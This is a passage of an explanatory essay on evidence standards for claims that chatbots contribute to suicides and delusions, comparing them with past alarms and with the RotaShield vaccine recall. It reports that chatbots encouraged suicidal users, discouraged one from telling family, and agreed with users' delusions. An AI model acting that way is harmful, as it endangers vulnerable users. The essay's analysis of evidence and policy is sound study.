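The 1997 and 2011 surveys of stereotypical kidnappings used the same method and found no detectable change in their number. The 1988 survey relied on police records that yielded only a handful of cases, and the researchers then redesigned the method, so the surveys do not show that kidnappings fell by half after 1988. The share of cases in which the kidnapper killed the child fell from 40% in 1997 to 8% in 2011. A campaigner could truthfully say that the number of kidnappings had not fallen, but a parent who heard only that would not learn that fewer of the children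 were killed.

#### Joel Best on definitions and examples

In *Dark Figures and Child Victims* (1989), the sociologist Joel Best found no evidence for 50,000 abductions by strangers and estimated that the most serious cases, those with a murder or a long absence, possibly numbered 200 to 600 a year. According to the publisher's description of his book *Threatened Children*, campaigners used "frightening statistics, compelling examples, and expanding definitions" to make their case.

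A story and a total are most persuasive together. A campaigner tells the story of Adam Walsh, a six-year-old who was kidnapped, and then says that 1.5 million children go missing each year. The total is that large only because it includes teenagers who run away for a weekend, but the audience pictures 1.5 million children like Adam. The story and the total might each be accurate, so checking them separately would not reveal that the story is unlike most of the cases counted.

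Campaigners do not always overestimate. *Measuring the Scope of Social Problems* (Best and Thibodeau, 1997) examined abductions by relatives. The first national survey of these abductions gave a far higher figure than activists had, but it used a broad definition. State agencies' records gave lower numbers, but the police probably failed to report many cases to them. A broad definition can therefore raise a researcher's estimate as well as a campaigner's, and unreported cases can make an official count too low.

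In 1985 James Wootton, an official at the US Department of Justice, agreed that many of the figures were inflated but thought the inflation could be useful, because the publicity had made people aware of a risk. He also worried about frightening children. Hodges cites a 1987 poll in which 76% of American children feared being kidnapped more than anything else. The inflated figures also directed that fear at strangers, although relatives and acquaintances carry out most abductions.

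### The RotaShield vaccine

In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine to protect babies against rotavirus, a stomach infection that was then putting about 50,000 American children in hospital each year. In trials before licensing, five of 10,054 babies who received a rotavirus vaccine developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. So did one of 4,633 in the comparison group. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and a government advisory committee asked for monitoring.

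Reports came in through VAERS, a national system where doctors, manufacturers and parents can report any illness after a vaccination. In the eight years before RotaShield, VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines. By early July 1999, it had 15 for RotaShield. Medical imaging had confirmed all 15 cases, and 12 of the babies had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

#### Fewer reports than chance would produce

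CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published by the US public health agency that month, works out how many cases to expect by coincidence. Before the vaccine, hospitals in New York admitted 51 babies with intussusception per 100,000 babies per year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so the number expected in the week after a dose was

1,500,000 × (7 / 365) × (51 / 100,000) ≈ 15

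CDC put the expected number of cases at 14 to 16. VAERS had received 11 reports of babies in the same group who fell ill within a week of vaccination. By the reasoning Stackpole applied to Dungeons & Dragons, the vaccine looked safe, or even protective.

CDC did not draw that conclusion, because it knew that doctors and parents fail to report many illnesses. It later estimated that about half of the cases after RotaShield had gone unreported. If so, the true number was about 22 rather than 11. The timing was also suspicious, since coincidental illnesses should be as common in the fourth week after a dose as in the first.

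CDC therefore looked at records that did not depend on anyone choosing to report. At Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 babies per year, compared with 45 among unvaccinated babies. The first rate was based on one sick baby, and after adjustment for age the estimated relative risk was 5.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's rate of 292 was based on three babies. Neither result was conclusive, but they were consistent with each other and with the timing of the VAERS reports.

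On 16 July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing rotavirus vaccination. It expected better data within months, and the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a short pause would do little harm.

#### The two controlled studies

*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) describes two studies that followed. In 19 states, researchers compared 429 babies who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar babies who had not. Vaccinated babies were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after the first dose. A second study, of 463,277 children in managed care, 56,253 of them vaccinated, found a risk 30 times as high. Both confidence intervals were wide, running from roughly 10 to over 100, but even the lower ends showed a large effect.

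The extra risk to each baby was still small, between one in 5,000 and one in 11,000. A headline reporting a thirtyfold risk and another reporting one case in 10,000 babies could describe the same danger, because the dangerous period was so short. At New York's rate, about 0.7 babies in 100,000 would develop intussusception in any five days. Thirty times that is about 21 in 100,000, or roughly one in 4,800.

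On 22 October 1999 the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* notes that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus does more harm. At the time the virus killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States and an estimated 600,000 worldwide. Researchers had established that the vaccine caused intussusception, but whether a country should use it still depended on how many children it would save there.

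Publicity also raised the count. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of babies who had fallen ill before mid-August, up from 15 in early July. Vaccination had largely stopped in between, so most of the increase probably came from doctors and parents reporting earlier illnesses. If a product were still on sale, the same rise in reports could be mistaken for an epidemic.

### What made the vaccine's risk measurable

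All four alarms began with reports that could not establish cause or frequency. With RotaShield, researchers knew what illness to look for, how soon after vaccination it should appear and how many doses doctors had given. They quickly compared vaccinated babies with others.

| Alarm | Outcome | Group exposed | Expected timing | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Whale | Suicides of children thought to have joined certain groups | Unknown number of members | 50 days in the story, but no recorded start dates | None reported |
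| Dungeons & Dragons | Suicides and murders together | About 4 million players | None stated | None reported |
| Missing children | Anything from running away to murder | All American children | Not relevant | Not relevant; national surveys measured frequency |
| RotaShield | Bowel obstruction confirmed by imaging | About 1.5 million doses | Mostly within a week | Two studies within months |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | Suicide, with differing rules for what counts as a link | About a billion weekly users of ChatGPT alone | None agreed | None reported |

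Iskander and colleagues attribute the finding partly to the illness being distinctive, appearing soon after vaccination and occurring about once in 10,000 doses. The old oral polio vaccine caused paralysis about once in a million doses. Effects that rare are much harder to detect, as are illnesses that develop slowly.

People find chatbot cases in much the same way as they found Blue Whale cases. Relatives search a dead person's account, sometimes after reading about similar deaths, and a group founded by people affected keeps a running total. But the supposed Blue Whale curators were mostly rumour, while nobody doubts that ChatGPT exists and replies to suicidal people. For some deaths, such as Sophie Rottenberg's, there is a transcript of what it wrote, so an outsider can check the part of the story that Arkhipova could not find. The Blue Whale count of 130 came with no transcripts of curators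 instructing the children who died.

The figures for chatbots resemble those for Dungeons & Dragons. Wikipedia's list of chatbot-linked deaths also mixes suicides with murders, and it contains far fewer suicides than coincidence alone would produce among ChatGPT's users. But the 11 vaccine reports show that a danger can be real even when the count is this low.

An article follows Best's pattern when it tells Adam Raine's story and then reports that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. Readers may imagine ChatGPT harming a million teenagers, but OpenAI's estimate includes people it may have helped. Unlike Walsh's figure of 50,000, the estimate came from a measurement and a stated definition.

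Chatbot cases have an advantage over RotaShield because a company's servers record every exposure to the second. Suicide is also a definite outcome, though delusions are harder to agree on. But it is harder to decide when to look for harm, because someone may talk to ChatGPT every day for a year, whereas a baby received at most three doses of RotaShield, on known dates.

Kaiser Permanente knew which babies had received the vaccine and which had gone to hospital, so its researchers could compare admissions among vaccinated and unvaccinated babies without asking anyone else for data. With ChatGPT, OpenAI holds the conversations, but hospitals and coroners hold the records of admissions and deaths.

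## What evidence each kind of claim needs

Until someone links chatbot companies' conversation logs to hospital and coroner records, most claims about chatbot harm will have weaker support than the finding about RotaShield. This is a bigger problem for claims about how often chatbots encourage suicidal people than for the claim that one did so, which a single complete chat log can show. Even a thousand such logs from grieving families would not show how often it happens.

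### Standards for existence, frequency, cause and trend

A few well-documented cases are enough to show that something happens. In such a case, researchers can identify the person, so nobody counts them twice, and someone outside the dispute has read the whole chat log. *Clinical assessment*, by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyses reports of drug side effects for the World Health Organization (WHO), says that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report. A single log might be incomplete or misleading, but several logs from unconnected people are unlikely to share the same fault.

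Chat logs can prove the claim that chatbots have encouraged suicidal users, because the encouragement is in the text. The claim that chatbots have caused suicides, even if it only means that such cases exist, needs evidence that at least one person would otherwise have lived.

Frequency claims need a defined case, a denominator and a known rate of detection errors. OpenAI gave a denominator and a rough definition when it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it gave no error rates. Suppose that an audit put the detector's false-positive rate between 0.01% and 0.03% and its recall between 60% and 90%. If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the lowest and highest estimates of the true share would be

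(0.07% − 0.03%) / (90% − 0.03%) ≈ 0.044%

(0.07% − 0.01%) / (60% − 0.01%) ≈ 0.10%

Among 800 million users, that is roughly 360,000 to 800,000 people. The range is wide, but it would rule out 10,000 or five million, which the published figure alone does not.

A claim about cause needs a comparison between what happened and what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently or not been used. For claims about chatbots in general, the comparison has to come from a controlled study, and for claims about one person, from the details of the case, such as whether a delusion was already fixed when the chatbot first endorsed it.

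A claim about a trend needs constant ascertainment, which means finding cases in the same way and with the same effort each time. Companies keep changing their detectors, so they would have to correct for the changes, for example by running the old and new detectors on the same week's conversations. If the old detector flagged 0.15% of users in 2025 and still flags 0.15% in 2027, while the new one flags 0.20%, the apparent rise comes from the new detector. If both flag 0.20% in 2027, more users are showing the signs that the old detector detects.

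The questions clinicians ask can similarly affect how many cases hospitals record. *The AWARE Framework* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) recommends adjusting the depth of questions about AI to the patient's problems and the time available, instead of questioning everyone equally. That makes sense for an interview, but the number of recorded cases will then depend partly on when clinicians think AI is relevant.

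Small counts vary by chance even when cases are found and recorded the same way each year. If a register recorded 10 deaths one year and 15 the next, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

### Judging one case as drug regulators do

Drug regulators often have to judge whether a medicine harmed a particular patient, without an experiment to help them. WHO's system has six categories:

| Category | What the evidence must show |
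|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response when the patient stops the drug, a distinctive event and, if necessary, a return of the problem on re-exposure |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, and a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a connection improbable, and plausible other explanations |
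| Conditional | Assessors need more data, or are still examining them |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, that nobody can supplement or check |

These categories fit chatbots fairly well if "drug" becomes "conversations with a chatbot". The London man who became manic after taking several drugs would be a "possible" case at most, because the drugs could explain his illness. Many of the 185 Human Line Project reports would be "unassessable", because the researchers at King's College London could not contact anyone for missing details.

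#### Stopping and starting again

Doctors can sometimes observe what happens to a delusion when the patient stops using a chatbot. For example, a woman's conviction that ChatGPT is a god might fade within weeks of her quitting the chatbot, then return when she starts using it again. If nothing else in her life changed, that sequence would be strong evidence that the conversations sustained her delusion.

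Other things usually change when a person stops using a chatbot. A hospital that takes away a patient's phone will probably also give her antipsychotic drugs and a chance to sleep, and any of these could explain her recovery. If she stops taking the drugs around the time she returns to ChatGPT, a relapse is just as hard to interpret. The product may have changed too. Someone who stopped using GPT-4o in July 2025 and returned that September may have found GPT-5 in its place.

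Doctors can't ethically send a recovered patient back to a chatbot to see whether the delusion returns, but some patients will go back anyway, and doctors can record what happens. Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to take a "technological history" that includes how the person responded to periods without the chatbot.

In its 13-item form for relatives, the Human Line Project did not ask whether the person had stopped using the chatbot, so nobody can tell whether stopping helped. Morrin and colleagues counted eight recoveries among the group's 185 reports, but the raters' agreement on recovery was low (kappa 0.35).

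Neither test is possible after a suicide. Nobody can observe whether the person would have recovered after giving up the chatbot, so under a strict reading of WHO's categories, the chatbot's link to the death cannot be rated "certain" or even "probable", whatever the chat log contains.

The Naranjo scale, a common alternative with ten scored questions, has the same limitation. Up to four points come from questions about stopping, restarting and placebos, and no suicide can score on these. A case needs nine points to be "definite" and five to be "probable". A suicide would get two points for coming after the conversations and one because the death is objectively confirmed. It would lose one if something else, such as long-standing depression, could have caused the death on its own. That would leave a total of two, or "possible", if the other questions added nothing.

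A low score for a suicide is not evidence that the chatbot was harmless. Researchers can learn more from people who had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt, because they can follow those people after they stop using a chatbot. But a chatbot's effect on suicidal thoughts may differ from its effect on deaths.

### Bradford Hill's considerations

To assess groups of reports, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses considerations set out in 1965 by Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Hill offered nine as aids to judgement and did not say how many must be met. The only essential one is that the cause must come before the effect.

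The table applies them to the claim that chatbots make delusions worse.

| Consideration | Evidence on chatbots and delusions |
|---|---|
| Strength: how much greater is the risk? | No measured relative risk |
| Consistency: do different researchers find the same thing? | Clinicians in Denmark, Britain and the United States describe similar cases, but mostly cases that came to their attention because something had gone wrong |
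| Specificity: does the exposure lead to one distinctive illness? | Partly; many of the delusions concern the chatbot itself, but delusions have many other causes |
| Timing: did the exposure come first? | Logs could show this, but few studies have them |
| Dose: does more exposure bring more harm? | Surveys link heavier use to worse mental health, but distressed people may use chatbots more |
| Plausibility: is there a credible mechanism? | Yes; chatbots tend to agree with users and can elaborate on their beliefs |
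| Coherence: does the claim fit other knowledge? | Yes; the content of delusions has long reflected people's surroundings |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Tested mainly with simulated users, who cannot fall ill |
| Analogy: does something similar have this effect? | Two people in close contact sometimes come to share a delusion |

The claim that chatbots could plausibly cause such harm has the best support. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a test in which every model reinforced simulated users' delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered help or a warning in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. But people can think of a plausible mechanism for almost any alarm. Patricia Pulling's mechanism, for example, was a supposed curse on her son's character in Dungeons & Dragons.

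Data on the strength of the association and results from experiments would do most to settle whether chatbots worsen delusions, but there is very little evidence of either kind. Researchers have good reason to investigate the question, and doctors have good reason to ask patients about chatbot use, but the evidence does not yet establish a general effect.

### More likely than not

A civil court does not need the kind of certainty that scientists look for. A plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. When researchers know the relative risk (*RR*), they can estimate the probability that an exposure caused a typical exposed person's illness:

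probability of causation = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*

A relative risk of 1.5 gives 33%, and a relative risk of 2 gives 50%, so some American courts have treated a doubling of risk as an important threshold in drug and toxic-substance cases. RotaShield's thirtyfold risk gives about 97%.

Nobody has reliably estimated the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users, and a jury would consider more than an average. If the logs show that a chatbot talked a wavering person out of telling their family, the probability for that person could be much higher than the formula gives. The civil standard suits claims about one death better than WHO's categories do, because a suicide can meet it.

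Civil verdicts are a poor basis for counting deaths. Suppose that ten juries each find a chatbot company liable on evidence that makes the chatbot's contribution 60% likely. Every verdict is correct under the law, but we should expect chatbots to have contributed to six of the deaths, not ten. If another ten families lose because the probability in each case is 40%, we should expect chatbots to have contributed to four of those deaths. A newspaper that added up verdicts would count all of the first ten deaths and none of the others.

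### The dispute over acting before proof

People who study chatbot harm disagree about what to do while the evidence is this limited. Some worry that weak numbers mislead the public and cast doubt on real harms. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that sensational reporting could create a moral panic in which people treat ordinary experiences as illness, drawing attention away from those who have been seriously harmed. A well-known label can also change what it describes. Someone who has read about "AI psychosis" may interpret an upsetting experience that way and report it to researchers in those terms.

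Earlier alarms give this worry some support. The claim that strangers kidnapped 50,000 children a year made children afraid of the wrong people. When an inflated figure is shown to be wrong, a company can also use the error to cast doubt on sound cases.

On the other hand, demanding proof could reward companies for keeping their data private. Mills Rodrigo attributes much of the public's ignorance to the "intentional opacity" of large technology companies. If critics have to establish how often chatbots harm people before anyone acts, and only the companies can measure it, a company can delay regulation by publishing nothing. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told Mills Rodrigo that the harm from cigarettes, too, became apparent only after people had taken up smoking.

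Some officials have acted without waiting for controlled studies. In December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General wrote to leading AI companies, calling "sycophantic and delusional" AI a danger to the public and asking for more safeguards.

Companies keep the relevant data private, which is a strong reason to make them disclose it but does not make any particular harm figure more accurate. It can justify distrusting OpenAI's 0.07%, for example, but not replacing it with a larger figure.

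Worries about moral panic and about delay can both be right. Au Yeung and colleagues warn about moral panic, but they also write that the debate over diagnosis "must not become a reason for delay". A legislator can require a safeguard because a harm is reasonably likely and still tell the public that nobody has proved it. The harder disagreement is over how bad it would be to act on a false alarm.

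### When a warning is justified and a ban is not

A simple rule makes that cost explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *C* the cost of acting, and *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the harm is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, while acting costs *C*. It is therefore worth acting when

*p* > *C* / *L*

In a hypothetical state, a million teenagers use chatbots. If the harm is real, chatbots cause ten extra deaths a year among them. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. The other numbers are invented.

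| | Warning on the app | Ban for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $200,000 for companies | $100 million in lost benefits, at $100 a teenager |
| Deaths prevented if the harm is real | 0.5 | 8 |
| Value of preventing them | $6.5 million | $104 million |
| Act if the probability of harm exceeds | 3% | 96% |

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the harm is real should support the warning but oppose the ban, because the ban takes something away from a million teenagers, most of whom would not have been harmed.

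The result for the ban depends heavily on how much chatbots are worth to teenagers. If the benefit is $20 per teenager instead of $100, the threshold falls to about 19%, and the same person should support the ban. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about policy. If chatbots also prevent some suicides, those lives should count against a ban.

Measures that impose little burden are not automatically worthwhile. Mills Rodrigo points out that the disclosures states now require are untested. If a warning prevents no deaths, even a small burden is unjustified, however likely the harm is. Some safeguards might do harm. Morrin and colleagues, in their proposal for assessing chatbots over long conversations, compare a chatbot that abruptly stops when suicide comes up to a therapist who walks out. In psychotherapy, endings that patients did not choose are associated with worse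 outcomes. That is indirect evidence about chatbots, but it is a reason to test such a safeguard before requiring it everywhere.

California considered both kinds of measure in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. He vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he promised to work on another bill that would let young people use AI safely.

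On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a compromise of that kind, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. From July 2027, default settings will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these limits. Time limits restrict teenagers more than a warning does and less than a ban, so they need an intermediate amount of evidence.

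### What California's reports will contain

Official figures are coming, but they will answer few of the questions about frequency. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), every company that offers a companion chatbot in the state must report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, beginning on 1 July 2027. The report must contain:

- the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year;
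- its procedures for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts;
- its procedures for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The office must publish data from the reports on its website. The first reports should cover referrals made in 2026.

The only number is a count of notices, not people. One distressed user might receive 20 notices in a month. A rise could reflect more distress, more users or better protection, since a company that starts sending notices after milder messages will report more of them. The law does not require companies to report how many users they have or specify whether notices sent outside California count.

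The law also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". But the annual report may include only the three listed items, which do not include the share of users with suicidal thoughts. Even a company that measures this share carefully must therefore leave it out of the report, although it is the most useful figure.

Legislators had considered asking for more. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, describes a version that would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot brought up the subject itself. The second count would have been especially informative because it concerns what the chatbot did. That version also required regular independent audits.

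The trade group TechNet and its allies objected that the reports and audits would impose significant costs on general-purpose chatbots with little benefit to users. They also said the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. The final definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and it is debatable whether that includes ChatGPT.

Adam's Law will provide other evidence, though it did not change the contents of these reports. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 a company that knows a child user has died or seriously self-harmed must keep the conversations that indicate self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. This should help coroners and courts. But the law does not require companies to keep the child's other conversations in a usable form, and those might reveal a different cause, such as bullying.

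By January 2028, California's attorney general must also open a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. By January 2029, companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million must have had an independent child safety audit and must then publish a summary. The site's description of the law mentions an annual public report from the attorney general, starting in 2028, but the law's text does not require one.

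Alerts to parents won't provide a reliable count either. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the law lets a company that identifies a credible and imminent threat connect the child directly to a crisis line instead, so a count of alerts would miss some of the threats that companies detected.

### International definitions and proposed registers

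The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) was meant to help governments report the same kinds of event. Like the OECD's monitor, it separates incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. According to beSpacific, the harms include injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

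These definitions fit poorly when the cause of a death is in dispute. An official can call the death an incident only after deciding that the chatbot contributed, and calling it a hazard is odd because someone has died. A register of chatbot-linked deaths would need a third category for deaths whose cause is unsettled. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) gives governments 29 criteria for describing incidents. Shared criteria would make reports easier to compare, but they cannot resolve a dispute about cause.

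Several researchers have proposed better ways of collecting cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers systems through which companies, users and victims could all report to an institution responsible for AI. It lists estimating insurance risks as one possible use. Voluntary reports would be a poor basis for such estimates without figures for how many people used each product and how many harms went unreported.

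In August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues suggested extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected drug side effects, to mental health harms from AI. Such a scheme could quickly reveal a new kind of harm, or a cluster of cases after a model update. It would not give the rate of harm, and publicity would affect the number of reports, as it did with RotaShield.

They also want an agreed definition of a case, possibly reached by a Delphi process, in which a panel answers questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panel would include psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such experiences. Researchers would still have to test the definition on real cases, because two doctors using it might classify the same patient differently.

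The surveillance system that Morrin and colleagues proposed in April 2026 comes closest to providing the evidence that frequency and causal claims need. It would link patients' transcripts to health records, which would also show changes in medication and the use of mental health law to detain or treat someone. Morrin and colleagues want it to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Because it would be a register of suspected cases, researchers would have to add information about chatbot users who never became ill to get a denominator, and a comparison group to get an effect size.

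### Four sentences rewritten

The faulty sentences below are invented, but they resemble published ones.

"Doctors have documented 35 clinical cases of mental illness linked to chatbots" is a claim that cases exist. Such cases exist, but 35 is the number of publications in a review, including surveys and an opinion article. An accurate version is "A 2026 review of 35 publications on chatbots and mental health includes five reports of single patients."

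OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it did not publish its detector's error rates. This estimate does not support the frequency claim "Half a million ChatGPT users become psychotic every week", which treats possible signs as a diagnosis, leaves out mania and implies that a new group falls ill each week.

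A reporter covering the Danish records study could write, "Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them." The sentence "Chatbots make mental illness worse, a study of 54,000 patients shows" would make a causal claim, and the study had no comparison that could test it.

A rise in lawsuits can be misreported as a rise in deaths, as in "Deaths caused by ChatGPT have nearly tripled since February." Lawsuits in one court proceeding nearly tripled, and some of them do not concern a death. The evidence would support this wording: "The San Francisco court proceeding against OpenAI grew from 12 lawsuits in February 2026 to the 33 that Focal News reported on 1 December 2026. This growth does not show whether deaths became more common."
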